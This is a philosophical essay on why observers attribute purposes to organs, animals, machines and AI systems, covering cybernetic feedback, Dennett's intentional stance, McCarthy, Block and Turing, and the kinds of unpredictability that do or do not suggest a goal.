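# Why observers see purpose in unpredictable behaviour: teleological language about evolution, free agents and AI

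## What it means to say that something acts for a purpose

Teleological language explains a thing or an event by what it is for or what it aims at. People use it about organs ("the heart is there to pump blood"), microbes ("the virus wants to spread") and software ("the model tried to win"). They spoke this way long before the word "teleology" existed. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined it in 1728 to name the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things.

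The model in the last example is a language model, an AI system that developers train on a lot of text to predict how a passage continues. They usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Suppose it was playing chess by typing its moves.

A speaker can mean different things by any of these sentences. The speaker may be attributing an intention, which is a mental state of aiming at a result and guides action through beliefs about how to reach that result. The speaker may instead be attributing a function, which is what a part or trait is for, whether or not anyone intended it. Or the sentence may be shorthand for a causal explanation that involves no purpose.

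As a claim about intention, a purpose sentence is true only if some mind holds that purpose. A heart has no mind, so the sentence about it could be true in this sense only if somebody designed hearts to pump. A virus is little more than genetic material in a protein coat and cannot hold beliefs about where the next host is. "The virus wants to spread" is therefore plainly false as a claim about intention, though hardly anyone means it that way. The chess sentence is harder to judge. It would be true if some state inside the model represented winning and, together with something like beliefs about the position, determined the moves. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such states.

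Function claims need a different kind of evidence. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Philosophers dispute why. On one common account, it is because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped, while the noise helped no animal survive. On the same account, the virus sentence can be read as true, though more of a virus's parts than of the whole virus. A surface protein has the function of getting the virus into cells if earlier viruses with that protein left more copies because it got them into cells. The model's function comes from the people who made it. If they rewarded it for winning games, the purpose of its chess play is to win, even in a game it loses, just as pumping is still the function of a diseased heart that can no longer pump.

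The causal reading removes purpose words altogether. According to *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, most philosophers who took up the subject tried to show that terms such as "function" and "goal" could be replaced with non-teleological ones. For the virus, the causal explanation is that variants that pass more readily from host to host become more common. For the heart, it is that contractions drive blood round the body and that an animal dies when they stop. For the model, it might be that training made certain moves likely in certain positions, and that a run of such moves often ends in checkmate. A statement about purpose is shorthand for such an explanation and is true when the explanation is true. It counts as shorthand only if the speaker could give at least a rough version of the explanation.

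Writers easily confuse these readings, even in technical work. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) defines teleology as the tendency to explain events by intentional design. By that definition, a cardiologist who says what the heart is for is making a claim about a designer, though few cardiologists would agree that they are.

### A stone, a thermostat, a sunflower and a chess player

A purpose, in the broadest sense, is the result for whose sake something exists or happens. Functions, intentions and goal-directed behaviour all involve purposes. Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to reach the same result from different starting points and adjusts when something obstructs it. The philosopher Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the traditional names for these two features, plasticity and persistence, and illustrates them with the water in mammals' blood.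 After an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the concentration is back near 90%.

A falling stone does poorly on both marks of purpose. It reaches the ground if nothing is in the way, but if it lands on a table it stays there, because nothing in the stone moves it toward the edge. It also has no intention, and it has no function unless someone is using it, for example to crack a walnut.

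A thermostat has a function because its makers built it to hold a room at a set temperature. Its behaviour is goal-directed only while it works, but it keeps its function even when it is broken. Few people would say it has an intention.

Sunflowers show goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. A young plant turns with the sun because one side of its stem grows faster than the other, and a seedling that has bent toward a window will bend back toward it if someone turns the pot. Biologists can also give the turning a function, even though it involves no belief about the sun.

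Explaining the chess player's move does require belief. She moves her queen next to the enemy king because she wants to give checkmate and believes that no piece guards the square. If she were told that a knight guards it, she would play something else, although nothing on the board had changed. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, accordingly places belief and desire within a broader theory of goals. On his account, an animal has eating as a goal if it reliably does whatever would lead to its eating, within the limits of what it can do. The chess player differs in that she does what she *thinks* will lead to mate, and she is sometimes wrong. To predict her moves, an observer has to know what she believes as well as what she wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and the term covers machines as well as people.

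Regular behaviour can still mislead an observer about which goal a system has, or whether it has one. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a thought experiment in which a robot fires a beam at anything blue, so that it looks designed to rid the world of blue objects. When a grey projector casts a blue hologram into the room, the robot keeps firing at the hologram, without effect, and leaves the projector alone. If its goal were to reduce the amount of blue, it would need to destroy the projector.

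Someone who says that the robot hates blue is anthropomorphising it, which means attributing human mental states or traits to something that is not human. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) narrow the term for their experiments to attributing a humanlike mind. They do not count calling a computer sluggish or a dog active, because neither trait is unique to people.

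### From final causes to feedback

Aristotle counted a thing's purpose among its causes. If a man takes a walk for the sake of his health, health is what later writers called the final cause of the walk. Aristotle applied the same idea to nature. In his physics, bodies such as stones move toward their natural resting places and stop when they arrive. Mechanistic physics left no room for final causes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* explains that a mechanical cause lies in the past, so a goal cannot be one, because it is a future state that does not yet exist.

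David Hume was more interested in why people see purposes than in whether the purposes exist. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757) he described a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". He argued that because people do not know the causes of what happens to them and are anxious about their future, they soon ascribe thought, reason and passion to those causes. Waytz credits Hume with identifying this combination of ignorance and anxiety as the trigger, but thinks that "universal" goes too far. In support, Waytz and colleagues cite evidence that children anthropomorphise more than adults do, and that people do it more in some situations than in others.

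In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable concept again. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The essay considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring its internal workings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way but toward no final condition, and neither does a gun, because the purpose belongs to whoever fires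 it.

In the 1943 scheme, then, teleological behaviour is purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides the object's behaviour. A thermostat set to 20°C is a simple example. A sensor reads the air temperature, T, and the device in effect computes an error, e = 20 − T. When e rises above half a degree, a switch turns the heater on. The room warms and e shrinks, and once e falls below minus half a degree, the switch turns the heater off. Heat leaks out through the walls, T drops, and the cycle starts again. The feedback is negative because the heater reduces the error that switched it on. If somebody opens a window, the room loses heat faster and the heater stays on for longer, even though the thermostat cannot detect the window.

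A thermostat's goal is the current setting of its dial, and the current temperature acts on its switch, so nothing runs backward in time. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces such devices back to a water clock that Ktesibios made in Alexandria in the third century BC, and describes the causation in them as circular. Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that scientists had rejected teleology chiefly because they took it to mean a cause that comes after its effect, and that in doing so they had also thrown out the useful idea of purpose.

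The essay also discussed faulty feedback. A machine that corrects its course too strongly overshoots, corrects back, overshoots by more and finally misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, in the brain, lift a glass of water in much the same way. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this feedback. Physiologists could test this claim about mechanism, which a mere change of vocabulary would not have produced.

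### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Taylor (1950) thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. Under them, he noted, even a still object counts as "behaving" if other things move around it. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, recounts another of his counterexamples, a torpedo that a ship tows by a rope fixed to its nose. The rope pulls the torpedo straight whenever it drifts, and the torpedo may well hit the ship in the end. Taylor argued that it too would be a teleological machine under the 1943 definitions. The example reflected his more general worry that an observer cannot identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

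Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a human driver, and plainly expected the answer "none". Malapi-Nelson reports that they dismissed several of Taylor's other points as merely verbal.

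The towed torpedo is a weaker objection than it first seems. In the 1943 scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the torpedo's behaviour is passive because the ship supplies the energy that moves it. But the scheme also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the air carries the bird, so a vulture soaring toward a carcass would not count as purposeful, though it surely has a goal.

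The torpedo is one of several counterexamples. Bedau points to a marble in a bowl, which shows both plasticity and persistence because it rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any moderate push. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended this general approach, tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with modified pendulums. If the weight hangs from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the temperature, two independent variables govern its swing. If the weight is steel and there is a magnet under it, two independent forces bring it back to rest. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Bedau thinks the approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value. Even if he is wrong about the reason, his counterexamples show that returning to the same state after a disturbance is evidence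 of a goal but not proof of one.

Some of the quarrel was about words. In a rejoinder, Taylor defined purpose in terms of belief and desire, acknowledging a debt to Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. His definition describes intention, whereas his opponents were describing goal-directed behaviour, which a homing torpedo can show without intending anything. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that the critics had mostly attacked the refusal to look inside the object and the choice of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the notion of feedback more or less on intuition.

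Taylor's worry about who picks the goal is harder to answer. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat's sensor, the heater stays off while the room goes cold. The householder wants a warm room, but the thermostat controls only the sensor's reading, which usually matches the room's temperature. In *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) applies this point to living things, arguing that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects that reach its own inputs, whatever outcome interests an observer. So there is a fact about what a feedback system controls, which an observer can discover by interfering with its inputs but may miss by only watching it run normally.

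Most everyday judgements about purpose come from this kind of watching, often from a single surprise. In October 2003 a trained tiger attacked the entertainer Roy, of Siegfried and Roy, on stage in Las Vegas, and many people said it had gone crazy. The comedian Chris Rock replied that the tiger "went tiger". Waytz treats the episode as typical of how people turn to mental explanations when an animal or a machine does something they did not expect. But their surprise depends on what they knew beforehand, whereas any goal would be the tiger's own. Observers who cannot predict a thing's behaviour often conclude that it acts on purpose, which raises the question of when that conclusion is sound.

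## Predicting a system by treating it as rational: the intentional stance

Dennett (1971) approached this question in *Intentional Systems* by asking how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He distinguished three ways of doing so, which he called stances.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Taking the physical stance, the player predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle somebody could trace the energy of each keystroke through every component until the machine printed its reply, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do this in practice. People take the physical stance toward computers mostly when something has gone wrong, for example when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

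From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and predicts the machine's move from what its builders designed it to do. Someone who had the program could follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. This works only if every part does its job. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock, where almost anyone can tell at a glance when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But an observer needs physics to predict what the clock will do when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium.

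A player who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer will make the best move it can and looks for that move. Dennett thought this was a human opponent's best hope against the best chess computers of 1971, because they were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. It is also the riskiest of the three methods, since a loose wire or a flaw in the program can make the prediction fail. A person can change stances without contradiction, treating the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as wiring when it needs repair.

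### Making an intentional prediction

The procedure in Dennett's 1981 account has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those desires, given those beliefs.

Dennett illustrates this with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right. The mouse ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, and it ought to want to eat and to avoid being eaten. An observer can therefore predict that it will go right, without having studied mice or knowing anything about this one's past.

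Dennett's rule for the second step is to attribute to the system, as beliefs, all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. This rule attributes slightly too much, since people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs. The observer has to explain separately how the system came to hold a false belief, and that explanation usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes what Jones told him may be right that Jones said it and that Jones is clever. In the third step, the observer attributes basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort, and then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises this assumption downward as the system makes mistakes.

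Predictions from the intentional stance are often rough. A chess player usually has dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. The stance may not show which of those the player will choose, but it rules out most of the legal moves. Similarly, an observer who cannot predict which shares a trader will buy today may be confident that the trader will avoid a certain kind.

### What unpredictability contributes to the argument

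The case for taking the intentional stance toward a particular system has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can in practice predict the system from its physics or its design.
2. Treating it as rational predicts it better than any equally cheap method does.
3. So an observer is justified in attributing beliefs and desires to it.

Dennett says the intentional stance should be useful when the observer has reason to suppose that the system is well designed and also doubts that predicting it from its physics or design is practical.

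When an observer can't predict a system from its physics or its design, attributing purposes to it is justified only if doing so improves prediction. Nobody who watches a hand throw a die can calculate from the physics which face will land upward, and knowing what dice are for doesn't help. Attributing desires to the die doesn't help either, because the resulting guesses will be right one time in six, no better than chance. Inferring purpose from unpredictability alone is therefore a mistake. Someone who accuses a computer of malice after an unexplained crash makes the same mistake, unless the supposed malice helps to predict the next crash.

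The second premise requires a comparison with other methods that take little effort, the most obvious of which is to expect a system to repeat its past behaviour. Dennett imagined a mouse that had learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar for food. If an experimenter moved the bar an inch farther away, an observer who relied on the mouse's past movements would expect it to take four steps and jab at the air. An observer who assumed that the mouse wanted food and believed the bar supplied it would expect a fifth step. Dennett thought the fifth step far more likely. In a similar example, an experimenter trains a man to choose the longer of two drawings. If the man then sees two equal lines, one of which looks longer because of an optical illusion, he will choose that one. An observer who went by the actual lengths could not predict his answer.

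Some systems fail both premises. Dennett suggests that the lectern in a lecture hall might believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as this one does. But everyone already knew it would, and the observer chose the belief and desire to match. The simpler assumption that the lectern will not move predicts its behaviour just as well.

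We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by treating it as rational, but that gives us no good reason to say that it has beliefs. Someone who says that it wants the room at 20°C can predict when the heater will come on, but an engineer can predict the same thing from the design, and so can a householder who has learned that the heater starts when the room gets colder than the dial setting.

Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat a few very simple beliefs, because he sees no sharp boundary between a thermostat and a person. Connected to different equipment, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about its states ties them to heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable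 dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without alteration, and it becomes more natural to say that its states are about the temperature of a particular room. Dennett sees no point in the series at which the device suddenly starts to have beliefs.

The argument's conclusion can also mean two things. In 1971 Dennett avoided the question of whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs and said only that attributing them helps people explain and predict its moves. By 1981 he was claiming that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. The first conclusion is about a useful method, and the two premises are enough to support it. The second needs a further premise about what belief is, and most objections to his view are to that premise.

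Even a very successful intentional prediction doesn't explain how the system produces its behaviour. Dennett expects more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians to answer "thirty-five" when asked for seven times five. This prediction assumes that they are rational, but it doesn't explain how a brain multiplies. He compares such explanations to loans of intelligence. A scientist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another has assumed something clever enough to read it, and must eventually replace that reader with a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything.

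### Patterns and compressibility

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) tried to show that beliefs and desires can be objective even though an observer finds them only by adopting a method of prediction. He began with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety printed dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternated with groups of ten white ones, forming five black bars down the picture. His program then added random errors, a few in one picture and so many in another that nobody could see the bars.

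Anyone can send such a picture dot by dot using 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the bars are mostly intact, a shorter message works: "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so listing nine wrong dots takes 90 bits, and the whole message is still much shorter than 900 bits. With ninety wrong dots, a plain list of exceptions is as long as the dot-by-dot message. A more efficient code would still save something, but once every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, mentioning the bars saves nothing.

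Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point record, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. He draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defines a series as random if nothing appreciably shorter will reproduce it. The length of the shortest description doesn't depend on the observer, but people differ in which patterns they can spot. For example, expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they lose much of this advantage over novices when the same pieces are placed at random.

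He extended the argument from dots to minds using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all update together at each tick of a clock. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the next state of the whole grid without error. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. An observer who used only the rule might have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to learn the next move. Another observer, who had guessed that the cells were playing chess and knew which cells stood for which moves, could predict White's next move by looking for the best one.

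Nothing in the Game of Life is hidden or random, so even if the chess player in the grid has the goal of giving checkmate, its behaviour is predictable in principle. The intentional description is valuable because it is much shorter than the cell-by-cell one, though it is occasionally wrong.

A short description need not mention a goal: five black bars form a real pattern but have no goals. Random behaviour also has a short description if the observer only wants to reproduce its statistics. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* says that the way to model coin tossing is to toss a coin. So compressibility supports a claim about purpose only when a description in terms of beliefs and desires compresses the behaviour better than simpler descriptions do.

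Some philosophers think real beliefs require more than a pattern in behaviour. Jerry Fodor held that the brain must contain corresponding structures, rather like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replies that selection can produce behaviour that follows sensible rules even if those rules aren't represented anywhere. The shape of a bird's wing, for example, fits principles of aerodynamics that aren't represented in the bird. Dennett accepts that brains may turn out to contain such sentences, but successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't establish that they do.

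### McCarthy on when the attribution is legitimate and when it is useful

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) distinguished between whether it is legitimate to say that a machine has a certain belief and whether it is useful. He proposed that the statement is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

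McCarthy thought that attributing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure they know very incompletely. On his account, an observer's ignorance can make it more useful to say that a machine believes something, but it cannot make the statement legitimate.

He also thought that mental descriptions would be useful even to someone who had the complete program, because its state at a given moment is usually not observable and a simulation of it in its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. Programmers can also use these descriptions to find faults. They may notice that a program is acting on a false belief, and then read only enough of the code to find where the belief is stored and how it got there. Some general truths about the program's behaviour may follow from its beliefs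 and goals even though no finite number of simulations would establish them.

McCarthy defined a machine's beliefs in terms of its internal state. For a machine of known structure, he would write a rule, B(s, p), which holds when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. Many such rules are possible, including silly ones, so he added a condition: the beliefs a rule assigns, which need not be true, should agree with people's ideas of what such a machine would believe in its situation.

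McCarthy treats deliberate action similarly. He counts a machine's output as deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This is a claim about something that did not happen, and he thought such claims get their meaning from a rough theory that people share. He imagined two ski instructors arguing about a pupil's fall. One says the pupil would have stayed up with bent knees, and the other blames his weight distribution. They can settle the matter by watching a film of the fall because they accept the same theory of skiing. Neither has to fully describe a world in which the pupil skied differently.

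### Beings who need only physics

If beliefs are whatever makes a system predictable to an observer with limited knowledge, a cleverer observer might find no beliefs. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that many people will find Dennett's approach too interpretivist, because it seems to make agency depend largely on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a version of this worry with a story, which Dennett retells, about Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They understand people the way engineers understand thermostats. The first premise of the argument is false for the Martians, so perhaps, for them, people have no beliefs.

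Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone dial as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Martians who saw only particles would not know what these cases had in common.

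Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the car's route. To a Martian who had never thought of people as having beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic.

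The reply is persuasive against Martians who calculate only what actually happens. Others might also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved his fingers differently, and then group the movements by their effect on the market. But they would then have discovered the category of ordering shares, in their own vocabulary.

If the reply succeeds, the first premise matters less than it seemed to. It explains why people need the intentional stance, but the stockbroker has beliefs whether or not anyone needs to mention them to predict him. Alan Turing remarked in 1948 that people feel little temptation to see intelligence in a thing they can predict. The Martians might feel none, but the stockbroker could still have purposes, since a creature can have them even if some observer can predict it perfectly.

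### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no pattern of behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. He was criticising Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block noted that human judges are easy to fool. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it printed one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. This program does not undermine Dennett's account, because an observer who knew the list of key words could predict its replies much better than one who thought it wanted to help its patients.

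Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a machine that would respond sensibly to anything someone might type. In his example, programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into a set time, such as an hour. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, and people could predict them from the intentional stance about as well as they predict one another. Yet Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence, because it only searches a list.

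One reply is that nobody could build it. Dennett points out that even a small increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If a person makes only twenty remarks, each chosen from a thousand possibilities, the list must cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. A real system that responds sensibly to whatever people say must therefore produce its answers more efficiently.

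This does not defeat Block's argument, because such a machine only has to be possible to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things. His example is a good objection to the claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that such predictability is evidence of belief, because no observer will ever meet the full machine. Smaller tables do exist, though. Many chess programs play their first moves from a stored list, and someone who watched only those moves would learn little about whether the program could find a good move by itself. Observers can guard against this by testing the program on positions that nobody could have prepared for.

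Block also denied that his view was prejudiced in favour of human brains. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved as people do, even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He claimed only that some internal processes, such as searching a list, do not amount to intelligence whatever behaviour they produce. Purpose can depend on internal causes in the same way. In a text reproduced in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), Block gives the example of a series of arm movements that is a throw if it has one mental cause, but might be a dance to get rid of ants if it has another.

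### Rival interpretations and irrational agents

Two observers may attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person and predict her equally well. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have both studied a woman called Ella and interpret her in mostly the same way. Each puts his mistakes down to noise, and over the years neither predicts her better than the other. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett says that even if Brown is right, his interpretation need not have been the better one all along, since Jones may have been right on as many other occasions when they disagreed.

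Dennett accepts that both patterns may be real, and that there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs was truly Ella's. He thinks such ties are possible but rare in practice for anything as complicated as a person, and he endorses McCarthy's analogy with code-breaking. A short coded message may have two unrelated solutions, but a long one almost never does. The analogy gives observers a reason to distrust a purpose they have inferred from a single surprising act, which is like a very short message. It is less reliable for long records of behaviour, because later mathematical work has shown that some rival interpretations fit any amount of behaviour equally well.

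Irrational agents cause a related difficulty, since the method begins by assuming rationality. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people revise what they think the agent knew or wanted before they question whether he is rational. They decide, for example, that he hadn't heard something or that he cared more about something else. With enough such revisions, an observer could fit beliefs and desires to any behaviour, and attributing them would then be useless for prediction.

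The excuses limit this because each one lengthens the description, just as each wrong dot lengthens the message about the black bars. Dennett gives the example of someone who defends a theory about a woman with a gun by saying that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, because of a fantasy she was having, which in turn had some further cause. Eventually the description of her beliefs and desires is no shorter than a plain record of what she did.

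The method still partly works when irrationality is milder, such as when people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things. Dennett holds that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, just as there is no correct wiring diagram for a partly melted amplifier. A defender of Fodor's view would say that the brain still contains a definite belief that the observer has failed to find.

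In extreme cases people abandon the intentional stance. Dennett describes an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant no longer asks what it would be reasonable for the patient to do and relies on this known quirk, as an engineer might with a faulty machine. Anyone who assumes the patient is rational cannot predict his behaviour, and in this case the unpredictability is evidence against attributing ordinary reasons to him.

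## Kinds of unpredictable behaviour, and which of them suggest a goal

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. So observers are tempted to see intelligence only in things they can't predict but that seem to have a plan behind them. A clock is too predictable, and the hiss of an untuned radio is unpredictable but doesn't seem planned.

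Turing concluded that one person might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. He had tried a similar experiment with chess, using a "paper machine", a person who follows a written program by hand. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) recounts an idealised version in which a rather poor player, C, plays against either another poor player, A, or the paper machine, which B operates from a different room. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it was. He also reported that playing against such a machine feels like "pitting one's wits against something alive".

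B's job is to work out every move the machine will make, which C can't do even though the program and the moves are the same. Whether B and C could both be right about the machine being intelligent or not depends on what intelligence is.

### Is the observer's response part of intelligence?

Turing headed this part of his report "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Proudfoot argues that by "emotional" he meant what philosophers now call response-dependent. On a response-dependent account of colour, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Her formula for machines uses Turing's 1950 imitation game, the test that Block criticised. A machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge in such a game with no limit on the topics. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an intelligent machine could still fail.

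Her main evidence is the design of the game. Turing scored the judge's response, asking whether the machine would fool the judge as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. If he had been interested only in behaviour, he could have set the machine a series of tasks, with no deception and no human contestant. He would have wanted to look at the machine's inner processes if those were what interested him, but he said in a 1952 radio discussion that once people can see cause and effect working in the brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

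On this reading, B's opinion doesn't count against C's, because Turing wanted an average judge, which excludes experts on the machine. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, denies that this makes intelligence depend only on the observer. Turing wrote that our judgement depends on our own state of mind as much as on the properties of the object, so the object's properties matter too.

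Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing's concept was response-dependent but thinks Proudfoot chose the wrong version of the idea. He argues that Turing used people's responses to fix what the word "intelligence" refers to. On such an account, a response can pick out a property without revealing its nature, much as people identified gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about atoms. An investigator could then ask what C was reacting to.

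Turing's sentence can be read more simply, since it is about the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent. B and C may disagree only because they have different evidence, even though the thing's intelligence is the same in both cases. This seems the better view of goals, at least, because a thermostat controls the same thing whether or not the householder has read the manual. An observer's failure to predict a system can then be at most evidence about its goals, and how strong that evidence is depends on why the prediction failed.

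### Five reasons why prediction fails

Some behaviour is random. A physicist can predict that about half of a large sample of iodine-131 will decay in eight days, but not when a particular atom will decay. According to standard quantum theory, no further information about the atom would help. Attributing a goal to the atoms would not improve these predictions.

Other behaviour is deterministic but chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start grow quickly. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, obeys Newton's laws. If an error in measuring its starting angle doubled every second, an error of a millionth of a degree would grow to about one degree in twenty seconds. Measuring the angle ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only a little over three seconds. Assuming that the pendulum has a goal would not improve an observer's predictions,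 even though its sudden lurches can look wilful.

Behaviour is often unpredictable only because it is too complex for a particular observer or because its rules are hidden. A pseudo-random number generator, for example, is a program that calculates a long series of digits from a starting number called the seed. Anyone who has the program and the seed can calculate every digit, but the digits look random to everyone else. Turing admitted in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been hasty in working out what to expect of them. Such surprise is not evidence for or against a goal, because the hidden rules could belong to a chess program or to a generator of meaningless digits.

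A system can also do the opposite of what an observer confidently expected. If a car that has started on ninety-nine mornings out of a hundred fails to start today, that is evidence that something has broken. A mechanic who finds a dead battery can predict that the car won't start tomorrow either. But sometimes an unexpected act shows that the observer attributed the wrong goal to the system. A dog may ignore its owner's whistle and run to the neighbour's kitchen door. If it runs to the same door the next day from the other side of the garden, the food there explains both runs, and the owner can predict a third.

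Finally, an observer may be unable to predict what a system will do at each step but still be confident of the result. This kind of unpredictability is the most promising evidence of a goal and the kind that most needs explaining.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. At each junction he has no idea which way the car will go. But he is sure that it will arrive at the airport, and he would be just as sure if the friend's house were in another part of the city and every turn were different.

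Astronomers can predict where a planet will be by working forward from its present position. A passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can't do this if he knows neither the streets nor the starting point. He can still predict that he will reach the airport by assuming that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction may fail. A driver who is lost still has the goal of reaching the airport, so an unpredictable result doesn't show that there is no goal.

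Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between the champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move he can find, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. According to Yudkowsky, when the weak player believes that Kasparov is better, he expects the game to end in one of the positions that count as wins for Kasparov. There are an enormous number of these positions, but the belief still has content because an enormous number of other final positions would prove it wrong.

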